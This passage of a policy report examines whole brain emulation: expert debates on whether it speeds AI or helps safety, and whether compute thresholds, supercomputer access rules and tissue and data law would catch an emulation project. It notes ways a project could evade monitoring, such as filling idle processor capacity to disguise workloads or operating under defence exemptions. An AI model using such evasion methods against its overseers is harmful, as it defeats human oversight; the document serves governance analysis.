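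The effect of openness depends on what researchers share. Open methods and software would let outsiders check claims like Eon's and make it harder for one organisation to gain a secret lead. A competitor would still have to pay for its own scans, which would probably be the most expensive part. Publishing a working human emulation would be much riskier, because anyone able to rent 20,000 H100s could run it, and no one could take it back. The 2014 recommendation covers methods and code, so a project could follow it while keeping its brain data private.

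The Carboncopies foundation is less worried about emulation. In an article for the foundation, *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, Wong (2024) expects early emulation work to be open-source and closely watched. He argues that copying someone would not make them smarter, that few people could stay angry for centuries, and that a hostile emulation would be noticed because it would use so much power and hardware.

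The last of these arguments is reasonable for an emulation that fills a data centre, but it fails if emulation comes late, because emulations can need very little energy in Sandberg's scenarios where neuroscience is the last obstacle. Wong also makes an exception for anyone based in the world's few largest data centres, and says these are under constant monitoring. But the companies that own them are among the organisations most able to build an emulation, so the monitoring would help only if someone independent did it.

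### The danger from partial emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay apparently by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Eckersley and Sandberg. He thinks a true human emulation would be very good for humanity because it would start with human values, could make itself more intelligent, and might then prevent other AI from killing everyone. But he objects to what researchers would have to build first.

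A partial brain emulation copies only some of the brain's useful mechanisms. It doesn't have to talk or think, so an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count. Benson-Tilsen argues that any project making real progress towards a human emulation will produce partial ones on the way, and that AI developers will use them to build more capable systems. In Benson-Tilsen's view, solving nearly all of the problems in emulation would be excellent, but solving anything from 5% to 95% of them would be "quite bad", and most projects that made progress would stop in that range.

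He expects partial results to come first because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. For example, fast electrical signals are easier to measure than changes in gene activity over hours. Researchers will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, which can make a model more capable without making it more human. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually become less human as its artificial learning rules took over.

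Starting with animals would not avoid the problem. While a careful project worked up from a mouse to a human, someone else could take the mouse emulation, greatly enlarge its cortex and train the result. A secret project could in principle keep its partial results to itself, but he thinks the work is too large and too slow for that to be realistic. A project could also try to copy a brain without understanding it, but the tools for copying a whole brain could also be used to copy a useful piece of one.

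A commenter objected that AI companies have no trouble improving their systems without neuroscience, so partial emulations would make little difference. If governments stopped the companies, none would be left to misuse the results. Benson-Tilsen replied that some AI research would continue under a ban, because small theoretical projects are hard to detect. Emulation research would give those projects new ideas without looking like AI research. His argument is therefore strongest during a ban on advanced AI, which is also when a human emulation would be most useful.

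He also pointed out that the plan to use emulations to make AI safe only works if a human brain can do something important that the best AI cannot. But then a project that got close to emulating a brain would have put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could copy it. If brains have no such advantage, partial emulations are fairly harmless, but a full emulation would not help much against advanced AI.

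Bostrom gave an earlier version of the warning in his 2014 book. He thought that work on emulation might lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying a particular person's brain, and that such AI might be especially unsafe. His argument depends on brain-like AI being more dangerous than the AI that would otherwise appear. Benson-Tilsen's argument applies to any kind of powerful AI, because he thinks any advance that brings it closer leaves less time to make it safe.

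### How much does brain research speed up AI?

The 2026 LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. Its formula is

speed-up in years = f × I/S,

where f is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, I is the investment, and S is the world's annual spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The central values are 3% for f and 7% for I/S, which give 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days. The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

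The 3% figure is based partly on history. The memo lists 20 major ideas in modern AI and finds a strong neuroscience influence on only two: artificial neural networks and the convolutional networks that transformed image recognition. Five others have a weak connection, and the remaining 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind most language models. The high value of 10% allows for a breakthrough. A 20% chance per decade of a discovery about the brain that saved AI researchers five years would speed up AI by an average of one year in ten.

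Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience, but he thinks this is because neuroscientists have not yet learned enough about the brain's algorithms to offer much. Small contributions from a field that has never come close to emulation are weak evidence of what it would contribute if it were halfway there. He also points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist says the aim is to discover "the core algorithm" of the brain. That funding suggests investors think there is something worth finding.

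The two estimates also concern projects of different sizes. Benson-Tilsen worries about a programme large enough to make serious progress, which would cost far more than $100 million. For $10 billion, the memo's formula gives a speed-up of 77 days, or a year with the high values. That formula may not hold at this scale, because a $10 billion programme would be far larger than current spending in the field.

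The memo's estimate seems about right for small projects. AI has recently improved very quickly with almost no help from neuroscience, so brain data would not remove any obvious obstacle. The biggest uncertainty is whether AI systems will become good at extracting useful algorithms from that data. If they do, results that human researchers could not have used might become valuable to AI developers.

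### Mapping the brain's reward circuits

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (“x-risk” means existential risk), Byrnes (2023) argues that whether the research is safer sooner or later depends on which part of the brain it covers. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers could use to build more powerful systems. A separate set of structures supplies innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion. Knowing how these structures work might help someone give an AI good motives, so Byrnes would like researchers to understand them soon and reverse-engineer the cortex later.

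A whole-brain map covers both the cortex and the structures behind the drives, but Byrnes expects it to help much more with the drives. The cortex is so repetitive that thousands of small studies have already sampled its circuits, and one more map would add little. A map is also a snapshot, so it doesn't show learning as it happens. The structures behind the drives contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and he estimates that laboratories characterise about ten a year, so the work would take centuries at that pace.

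Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers. They object that the brain samples mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. AI developers currently rely heavily on people's ratings of a model's answers, which shapes what the model does but may leave its underlying goals unchanged. Byrnes played some part in bringing about their essay and reports that a White House document on funding priorities cites it.

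Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen debated this below the 2026 essay. They agree that a project aiming for a full human emulation would probably do harm. Benson-Tilsen is unsure how much mapping alone would help AI developers, but he doubts funders can tell safe projects from dangerous ones. He recalls that earlier funders backed AI safety research that ended up speeding up AI. He also thinks research that avoids the core of how intelligence works will not explain what a very intelligent mind values.

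Some of the disagreement comes from different forecasts for AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks artificial general intelligence is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, which he admits is an unusual view. Byrnes puts the chance of it taking that long somewhat below 50%. If it is decades away, it makes sense to avoid anything that might bring it sooner. If it is closer, losing a little time may be worthwhile to learn how to give AI good motives. But Byrnes himself estimates that a human wiring map might not be ready until 2040 or 2050, which would be too late to help if advanced AI arrives in the next few years.

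### Emulations as a way to make AI safer

Salamon argued in the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, that emulations could give a careful project more time. If a country were four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb, and could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, those researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

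This benefit needs a hardware overhang, because only an owner with plenty of spare computing could run researchers that fast. The same spare computing that makes a late breakthrough dangerous for everyone else would give Salamon's careful leader time to think. An early emulation that filled the largest machine would run at about human speed and give the leader no extra time. Even at five times human speed, about the most that today's hardware might allow, researchers would get only 20 years of thinking from four calendar years. Salamon's plan therefore works best if the leader is trustworthy and far ahead, but the overhang it needs is most dangerous if the leader is untrustworthy and has only a small lead.

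Salamon did not think emulation would be a stable stopping point. If human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated ones can do it faster. She was least certain whether anyone could make emulation arrive first. Its three main inputs, hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, also speed up brain-like AI.

If emulation did come first, the world would have to get through two dangerous transitions, as 80,000 Hours notes. Let a be the chance of catastrophe from AI if it comes alone, e the chance from emulation, and b the chance from AI if emulations are already there to help. Emulation first is safer only if

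1 − (1 − e)(1 − b) < a, or b < (a − e)/(1 − e).

If the risk from AI (a) is 20% and the risk from emulations (e) is 5%, emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI to below 15.8% to make up for the danger they added. Such a reduction may seem plausible to someone who thinks AI is very likely to end in disaster, but it is much harder to justify for someone who already expects AI to go well.

Emulation now looks very unlikely to come before advanced AI. Salamon mentioned another order that still seems possible, in which a partly controlled AI helps researchers build emulations, and the emulations then help to design more advanced AI. This would require AI developers to stop improving their systems for the year or more that emulation would take, even though better AI systems would be easier to build than emulations.

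To estimate how much early funding would help in that situation, the LessWrong memo supposes that governments have paused AI, that emulation will take T = 12 months, and that $100 million spent beforehand would save D = 0.3 months. The saving matters only if the pause would collapse during those 0.3 months, after emulation would be ready with the funding but before it would be ready without it. If the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the probability of this is about hDe^(−hT), where e ≈ 2.718. The probability is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals D/(eT), or about 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure.

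It then assumes a 1% chance that governments agree to such a pause and that emulations are useful during it. It also assumes that emulations would reduce existential risk by ten percentage points if they arrived in time. Multiplying the three figures gives a reduction in existential risk of three in a million for $100 million.

The memo does not compare this benefit with the harm from bringing AI forward by 0.8 days, but its figures allow a rough comparison. If an extra year before advanced AI would reduce existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days would do more harm than the earlier emulation would do good. Most people who worry about AI risk would probably expect a year to reduce the risk by more than that, so on these figures they should not fund emulation research as a way to make AI safer.

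Brain mapping could still be worth funding for Byrnes's reason, which the calculation leaves out. If an extra year lowered the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about two in 100,000. A $100 million mapping project would more than offset that if its findings about human motives raised the chance of safe AI by more than two in 100,000.

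## Would existing controls on computing catch a brain simulation project?

A company that ran a brain emulation on its own chips would probably not have to tell any regulator. Researchers who use a public supercomputer do have to describe their project first, but the reviewers are looking for good science and would be more likely to approve the project than to stop it. Laws on advanced AI mostly apply once a developer has used a certain number of operations to train a model. An emulation might need very few training operations, because most of its learning took place in the scanned brain.

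Compute governance means steering a technology by tracking or restricting access to the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for applying it to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, so governments struggle to control them. Chips are physical objects, and four properties make them easier to govern. Large AI projects are detectable, because they often need thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that uses a lot of power. Owners can stop other people using their chips. Computing power is easy to measure and report. A few firms dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a regulator has few companies to deal with.

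### Do the four properties hold for brain simulation?

A cluster of 20,000 H100s, about the size a human emulation needs, would draw roughly 30 megawatts, which the electricity company would certainly notice. But at the end of 2025 the world had enough AI chips to fill about 800 clusters of that size, and finding a cluster doesn't show whether it is running a chatbot or a brain simulation.

The pattern of computation might reveal a brain simulation. Brain simulations such as CerebroSim leave nearly all of their processors' arithmetic capacity idle, while AI training usually keeps chips much busier. Sastry and colleagues list privacy-preserving workload monitoring among the options for regulators, and such a monitor could perhaps be trained to recognise a brain simulation. However, the owner could disguise the simulation by filling the idle capacity with unrelated calculations.

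Denying a project the best AI chips would not necessarily stop it. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used general-purpose processors, and Fudan's human-scale model ran on GPUs that each had only a fifth of an H100's memory. Neuromorphic chips are another alternative, though today's neuromorphic machines are still far too small.

A chip's operations are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to whether the chip could run a brain emulation, because event-driven software might need far fewer operations for the same model. Memory is a better guide, since an emulation that can learn has to store its synapses however efficient the software is.

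Of the features of computing that make it possible to control, concentrated supply applies best to brain simulation. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all fast memory, so a simulation that needs a lot of it depends on even fewer suppliers than one that only needs arithmetic. A slow simulation could use ordinary memory, which more firms make.

Sastry and colleagues also recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from the rules, to limit the intrusion on everyone else. A regulator who followed this advice would exempt any brain simulation that did not count as AI.

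### Public supercomputers

Most large brain simulations so far have run on public machines, where administrators decide who gets computing time. JUPITER and Leonardo belong to EuroHPC, a joint supercomputing programme. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation for the programme, users normally get free computing time through peer review, most users must openly share what they learn, and the host of each machine must report every year on how users spent their computing time.

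These conditions have large gaps. Peer review covers only the Union's share of computing time, which is at most half on the biggest machines. The host country allocates the rest. Small companies working on private innovation don't have to share their results. The Union can also ask for direct access for work it considers essential to its security and defence.

Under the 2021 text, use of the machines was to "focus on civilian applications". The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) removed those words from the article and added "security-use needs" to the purposes the programme's systems should serve. A military brain simulation would therefore no longer conflict with any stated civilian focus. The change fits a wider shift in policy, as another EU regulation describes investment in defence and dual-use technology as something to promote.

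The 2026 regulation also provides for AI gigafactories, which should have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful public AI centres. The Union will pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and the participating countries must at least match that. If the Union and the countries each paid 17%, public bodies would control 34% of the computing time and a private consortium the other 66%. Public representatives would have to approve any significant change in a gigafactory's strategic purpose, and any access deal with a foreign organisation that raised security concerns. They would not have to approve each project, so an emulation company based in Europe could presumably rent time like any other customer.

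In the United States, the main route to the fastest open-science machines is the Department of Energy's INCITE programme. It is open to researchers from universities, government laboratories and industry, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026). Reviewers judge scientific merit and whether the software is ready for such a large machine, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *DOE INCITE program seeks 2026 proposals*. Neither criterion covers the possible consequences of a project's success.

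The size of the awards is a more effective limit. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* offers up to 60% of the time on two exascale machines, Frontier and Aurora, and gives an expected range of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours for most awards. Frontier has about 9,400 nodes, so 2 million node-hours is roughly nine days on the whole machine. At the speed of Fudan's Digital Brain, that would produce two or three hours of simulated brain activity, which is useful for neuroscience but too little to use simulated brains as a workforce. A team can request more time if it justifies the need.

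The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *OLCF Policy Guide* also bans classified information, weapons design and personally identifiable information from the facility's machines. The ban on personal data could complicate an emulation of a named individual. But these rules cover open science, and the Department of Energy, which owns the facility, also owns El Capitan, which mainly serves the American nuclear weapons programme. The government would therefore not need to apply to INCITE to run an emulation in secret.

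Japan's rules for Fugaku are stricter about purpose. Under RIKEN's *Regulations for Use of the Supercomputer Fugaku* (2021), users may work only on the project in their application, must pledge to obey export-control law, and must publish or report their results. RIKEN can check that they comply and cancel their access if they don't. Another version of the rules lets RIKEN refuse an account after an export-control review, or if it suspects a criminal or improper purpose. RIKEN's *How to Use* notes that the machine is open by law to researchers in Japan and abroad. Its use must contribute to science and technology, which a brain simulation clearly does, and the mouse cortex project ran on most of the machine.

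The only access rule that seems to have held back a brain simulation was Leonardo's limit on job size, which had nothing to do with safety.

Governments could still learn about brain simulation work early through the rules for access to public computers, as long as the work stays on those computers. It is less likely to stay there as it becomes more valuable, because companies now own most of the world's AI computing capacity.

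### Laws that count training operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, which gives the developer extra duties. California and New York have passed laws on "frontier models", defined by a threshold of 10^26 operations. The state laws may not last in their present form, because a draft federal bill from June 2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

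An emulation running in real time at 10^19 FLOP/s would perform 8.64 × 10^23 operations a day. Its total would pass 10^25 operations after about 12 days and 10^26 after about 116. If the laws counted these operations, an emulation that ran at this rate for four months would exceed every threshold.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models after training, compared existing computing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty on inference, which means running a finished model. Running an emulation is much closer to inference than to training, so its owner could operate it for years, or run thousands of copies, without adding to the total counted towards a threshold.

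An emulation might also use very little training compute. A language model starts with random numbers and learns everything it knows from data, which takes an enormous amount of computing, whereas an emulation would get its knowledge from the wiring and synapse strengths in a scan. No law would count the original brain's decades of learning as training FLOP.

The project would still have to adjust the model until it behaved like a brain, and a regulator could reasonably call that training. At 10^19 FLOP per simulated second, it would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after a million simulated seconds, or 1,000 test runs of about 17 minutes each. Fitting a full-size human model this way could easily cross the threshold, but the project might do most of the fitting on a much smaller version, as Fudan's team did.

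The total would also depend on whether the regulator counted the operations actually performed or those the processors could have performed. CerebroSim sustained 24.4 petaFLOP/s on nodes with a combined peak of about 2,200 petaFLOP/s. Running continuously, it would reach 10^25 operations in 13 years by the first method and in 53 days by the second. The two methods differ much less for AI training, so lawmakers have had less reason to worry about the difference.

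Even a project over the threshold might fall outside the laws. California's law covers only models that are trained on a broad set of data and can be adapted to many tasks, and a scan of one brain probably doesn't qualify as broad data. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include the kind of project that worried Shulman. It also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, though a project would lose that exemption if a company sold the emulation's work.

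Rules could also depend on what a model can do, however much computing went into it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, has the National Security Agency's director use classified tests to decide which AI models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

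In principle the test could cover an emulation, since a copy of a skilled hacker would have the hacker's abilities. A copy of an average person would not meet it, even though many such copies together might matter a great deal. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. Its access scheme is built around a planned release, which an organisation that wanted to keep its emulation to itself would not have.

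### Rules that measure the machine

A rule based on the size of the computer would avoid the argument about training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a US executive order of October 2023, which required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

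A 20,000-chip emulation would have stayed below that threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the cluster would reach 2 × 10^19. Even Nvidia's highest advertised figure for the chip, which uses 8-bit numbers and skips calculations involving zeros, would bring the cluster to only about 8 × 10^19. An emulation with long-term memory could need up to 62,500 chips, which would have crossed the threshold only if the government used the higher figure.

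American export law has a much lower threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised rules from 2022 that restrict exports of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment. The rules in force in August 2026 define a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaFLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet.

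The emulation cluster easily meets the definition. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 34 teraFLOP/s for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, so 20,000 of them reach 680 petaFLOP/s, and about 3,000 are enough to qualify. At 32 chips to a rack, those 3,000 would fill 94 racks. If each rack is four feet square, as in the bureau's example, they would cover about 1,500 of the 6,400 square feet that the definition allows, leaving plenty of room for aisles.

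A neuromorphic machine might not qualify at any useful size. Jülich's JUBIS has 656,640 cores. Even if each did a billion 32-bit operations per second, the total would be under 0.7 petaFLOP/s, about 1/300 of the threshold.

Meeting the definition matters only if something crosses a border. An American company that builds an emulation cluster in the United States exports nothing, and most of the world's AI computing capacity is already there. The controls have also not kept large machines such as LineShine out of China.

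Proposals for international AI agreements would go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four set numerical thresholds, and three of those include limits on a machine's size or speed. The owner needs a licence or must accept monitoring above a "regulated" threshold, and the activity is banned above a "strict" one. The table shows where an emulation cluster would fall.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | 20,000 H100s |
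|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | Below |
| US export definition | 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, in a limited space | Above |
| Scher proposal, regulated | 16 H100s | Above |
| Miotti proposal, regulated | 10^17 FLOP/s | Above |
| Miotti proposal, strict | 10^19 FLOP/s | Above |
| Aguirre proposal, regulated | 10^18 FLOP/s | Above |
| Aguirre proposal, strict | 10^20 FLOP/s | Below |

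All three proposals target AI data centres but would incidentally cover a human brain emulation. The lowest threshold would also affect ordinary neuroscience, because a mouse-scale model could need up to 25 H100s for memory alone.

Cloud companies could act as a check on anyone who rents the hardware. Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments might require these companies to report how much computing their customers use for training. As of December 2026, no American rule in force appears to require cloud providers to ask large customers what they intend to run. Such a rule would be fairly easy to apply to emulation, since few customers rent 20,000 connected chips, but it would not cover Google or other companies that own their data centres.

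### What would a workable rule need?

To apply a rule on brain emulation, regulators have to find the project and then distinguish it from both AI and harmless neuroscience, and no single trigger lets them do all of this.

A threshold of one petabyte of fast memory in one connected system would identify machines large enough to hold a human-scale model, which needs at least 12,500 H100s. American export officials considered including memory or the speed of connections between processors when they replaced an outdated formula for computer performance in 2006. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), every alternative they considered was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. They chose a formula based on 64-bit arithmetic instead. A memory threshold would be hard to define now too, because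 a regulator would have to decide which memory counts as fast and which chips count as connected.

A one-petabyte memory threshold would also sort past simulations badly. It would have missed Fudan's model of 86 billion human neurons, which ran on GPUs with 224 terabytes of memory in total. It would have caught the mouse cortex simulation, which had only 9 million neurons, because that ran on Fugaku, whose nodes have 32 gigabytes each, or about 4.7 petabytes in total. This result is partly defensible, since Fudan's model could not learn. Still, a memory threshold would mostly catch AI data centres.

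A control based on neuron counts would have the opposite problem, because it would catch simulations that could not do a job, including Fudan's model, CerebroSim and even the K computer's cerebellum.

The most direct trigger is a project's purpose, which operators of public supercomputers already ask about. People can lie about their purpose, but a compulsory declaration would still help, because a false answer would give prosecutors a simple offence to charge and might encourage an employee to report it. It would also settle what counts as a brain project before anyone had a reason to dispute the definition.

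The revoked 2023 order is a precedent for a reporting threshold based on biological data. Its threshold was normally 10^26 training operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A brain scan is not sequence data, so the order would not have covered an emulation. A similar rule could cover connectomes and large recordings of neural activity. Controls on the scans themselves would apply earlier and raise separate questions of research ethics.

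A rule could apply these triggers in two stages. Any operator of more than a petabyte of connected fast memory would have to ask its users whether they were running a model of a mammalian brain. Those who answered yes would register, but would face further checks only if the model took its wiring from a real connectome and had synapses that could change over the long term. None of the human-scale simulations so far would reach the second stage, because both Chinese models have fixed synapses and statistical wiring. A human emulation that could learn a job would reach the second stage unless its owner lied or avoided the memory threshold.

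This would place very little burden on open neuroscience. Shiu's fly brain model would fit in less than a gigabyte, and even mouse-scale models would be far below the threshold. The few teams that use whole supercomputers already write long applications, so one more question would hardly slow them down.

Export-style controls on brain models would burden research much more. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" to include models, formulae and spoken communication. If the US government put brain emulation on its control list, American researchers might need a licence to discuss unpublished work with foreign colleagues. Published research is generally exempt, but much of the field depends on sharing data before publication. Such a rule could have delayed the American and Japanese team behind the mouse cortex simulation without improving safety.

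### How cheaper hardware would weaken the rule

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises existing thresholds for staying fixed while AI changes. The computing used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months and grown 350 million-fold in 13 years. A fixed threshold soon covers models that no longer count as advanced, so regulators may want to raise it.

Emulation has a different problem, because human brains are not getting bigger. If a human emulation needs a petabyte today, the same software will still need a petabyte in 2048. A fixed threshold will still catch it then, but regulators would miss it if they raised the threshold to keep up with AI.

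But if the threshold stays fixed, regulators will have to watch more computers as memory gets cheaper. At $35,000 per chip, a petabyte of H100 memory now costs about $440 million. If the price fell tenfold every 6.5 years, a petabyte would cost $4.4 million after 13 years, and thousands of companies could own that much. Prices will probably fall more slowly, but a regulator who can question every owner today might eventually have to rely on random inspections.

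If better software could compress an emulation to fit on one chip, the threshold and any other rule about large computers would fail to catch it. But the compression would probably start from a full-size emulation, so regulators would have their best chance of detecting a project during its first few runs, while it still needed a whole data centre.

### Objections to controlling computers

Critics of compute thresholds often complain that nobody checks the numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the jurisdictions it examined rely on developers' own reports and have no independent technical way to tell whether a figure is accurate or a project has gone unreported. Developers can also stay under a threshold by splitting the work between sites or by training a small model to imitate a large one.

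Splitting the work is harder for a brain emulation. Every part of the brain has to exchange spikes with the others as it runs, so moving half of it to another city would add several milliseconds to each message between the halves. Some signals in a real brain take tens of milliseconds and could tolerate this delay, but those on short connections could not, so modellers would have to avoid cutting the short ones. Sastry and colleagues mention physical limits on networking between chips as a possible way to enforce a cap on AI training. Such limits would probably slow an emulation too, since communication is already one of its main bottlenecks.

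Critics also worry that the controls would concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. If only licensed organisations could run an emulation, the licences would probably go to large companies and governments, the same organisations whose power is the concern. Registration is safer than licensing because it tells outsiders about projects without deciding who may run them, as long as the register goes to a legislature or a court as well as to the security services.

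Restricting chips can also push other countries to make their own, which reduces the regulator's influence. Sastry and colleagues accept this risk and suggest reviewing the list of controlled technologies regularly. There is little reason to take the risk for emulation, because a human emulation is probably decades away and anyone who cut off a rival's chips now would lose that influence long before there was an emulation to prevent.

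Partial emulations are the hardest case for these controls. An AI developer could build one useful mechanism from the brain into an ordinary model, using no more computing than its competitors. If the model was large enough, the AI laws would apply, but nobody would see that the mechanism came from the brain. Sastry and colleagues concede that dangerous systems which need little computing require other kinds of regulation. If Benson-Tilsen is right that partial results are the main danger, compute governance misses most of the problem.

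Existing controls on computing would also do little about government projects. An executive order binds a state only until its leader changes it, and the European rules already exempt defence work. A foreign government might detect a secret emulation cluster from its power supply, but an AI cluster would look the same. Inspectors would have to go inside to tell which it was, and no treaty currently gives them that right.

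## What oversight covers brain data, experiments and simulated minds?

Controlling brain tissue, scans and finished models may matter more than controlling AI chips. At the end of 2025, the world had enough AI chips to run about 800 human emulations, but nobody had a complete map of a human brain. A complete brain scan also has few uses besides studying or emulating that brain, while large computers have many other uses.

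Brain scans are much harder to steal than finished emulations. Even after 128-fold compression, electron microscope images of one human brain would fill 16 to 22 million terabytes. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 400 years or more, compared with a few weeks for a finished emulation. Scanning is also hard to hide because it needs a donated brain and possibly thousands of microscopes, but overseers would have much less to monitor once a working emulation exists.

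### Tissue, scans and published maps

Consent law applies first to the brain tissue. In England, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent before researchers store a dead person's tissue. The person can consent in advance, or a representative or close relative can consent after the death. American states have similar laws on donating bodies. But people often consent to research in general, and someone who left their brain to dementia research ten years ago probably never considered that a company might try to run a copy of it.

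The English rules are looser for tissue left over from a living patient's operation. Researchers can use it without consent if an ethics committee approves the project and they cannot identify the patient.

The Human Tissue Act covers material that contains cells, so microscope images fall under data protection law instead. That law is weakest for scans of dead people's brains, which are the scans an emulation needs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to dead people, although member states can add their own rules (Denmark protects personal data for ten years after death). In the United States, the main federal rules on human research define a human subject as a living individual. Federal privacy rules protect medical records for 50 years after death, but they mainly bind healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. A technology company that obtained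 a scan would probably fall outside them.

Mapping every synapse destroys the brain, so the subject of a complete scan is always dead. A living volunteer's MRI can therefore have stronger legal protection than a complete map of a dead person's synapses, even though an MRI is far too coarse to be used to emulate anyone.

The Human Brain Project tried to go further than the law on data protection. In a 2017 opinion, summarised in Human Brain Project (2023), its ethics team said researchers should take privacy concerns seriously even when no regulation covered them, and recommended building privacy protection into the project's software from the start. These commitments applied only to the project.

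Access terms for published connectomes add little protection. The teams behind the largest fly and human maps let anyone download them. This openness is good for science, and a fly map is no threat to anyone. But if a team released a whole human connectome on similar terms, anyone could use it to build an emulation, and stricter terms later would not affect copies already downloaded.

### Dual-use review in the Human Brain Project

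Dual-use research is civilian research that also has military or security applications. *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* (Ulnicane, 2020) describes how the Human Brain Project handled such research. Ulnicane co-chaired the project's dual-use working group, so she writes as an insider.

Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that funded most of the project's work, had a binding rule that research must have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Applicants filled in an ethics checklist, which became part of the grant agreement, and the European Commission could check their answers through reviews and audits. But military organisations could take part, and researchers could develop technology that armies might want, provided the research had a clear civilian focus. A brain simulation designed to study epilepsy would presumably have qualified, even if an intelligence agency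 could later use the same software.

Ulnicane also found that the Commission's definition of dual use made many scientists think the issue did not concern them. The Commission took the definition from export control law, which deals with goods, software and technologies, and someone doing basic research on neurons may have none of these to declare.

The Human Brain Project spent about 5% of its budget on social science and the humanities, or about €30 million if that share applies to the whole €600 million. Some of this work went beyond ordinary research ethics. In *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*, Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues (2018) considered how such a project should manage catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use* reports that the project also consulted 2,289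 people in 12 countries about military and security uses of its research.

In December 2018, the ethics team published its opinion on "responsible dual use". The team asked whether political, security, intelligence or military uses of research could threaten people's safety or well-being, instead of separating civilian from military research. It also counted research as "of concern" if its researchers had not responsibly considered such uses. The team recommended that the project review its own work and consider conditions for partnerships with institutions that take military funding. It also wanted the EU to set up an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with political, security, intelligence or military potential. According to Research Professional News, the team acknowledged that open science makes it harder to manage how people use brain research.

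The opinion was advisory, but the project's governing bodies approved it and set up a working group with members from every division, including brain simulation. The team's definition does not use the word "emulation", but it covers "brain inspired developments in information and communication technologies", which is broad enough to include one.

This working group is probably the closest thing so far to a review board for brain simulation. Ulnicane describes how it was set up but gives no example of research it stopped or changed. In 2020 she knew of no other large brain project developing anything similar. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly funded the American BRAIN Initiative, explicitly to develop neurotechnology for military use.

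### What do the OECD and UNESCO recommend?

In December 2019, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology, the *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology*. It is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that sign up to do their utmost to follow it. The Recommendation defines neurotechnology as devices and procedures that "access, monitor, investigate, assess, manipulate, and/or emulate" people's neural systems, so it covers emulations of humans but not of mice.

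Several of the principles would be useful for emulation. Researchers should obtain adequate consent, keep brain data traceable and use data access agreements where appropriate. They should also avoid "hype, overstatement, and unfounded conclusions", which would rule out announcing an uploaded fly when the main evidence is a video. But the principles' stated purpose is responsible innovation for health, so only the general principle on unintended use and misuse would cover an emulation built to do office work.

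The OECD defines personal brain data as data on the structure or functioning of an identifiable person's brain. The definition does not require the person to be alive, so it could fill part of the gap left by data protection law. It would probably not cover an emulation like Emma, the fictional emulation based on thousands of volunteers, once nobody could trace any part of her to a particular donor. China, where teams ran both of the simulations with 86 billion neurons, is not an OECD member.

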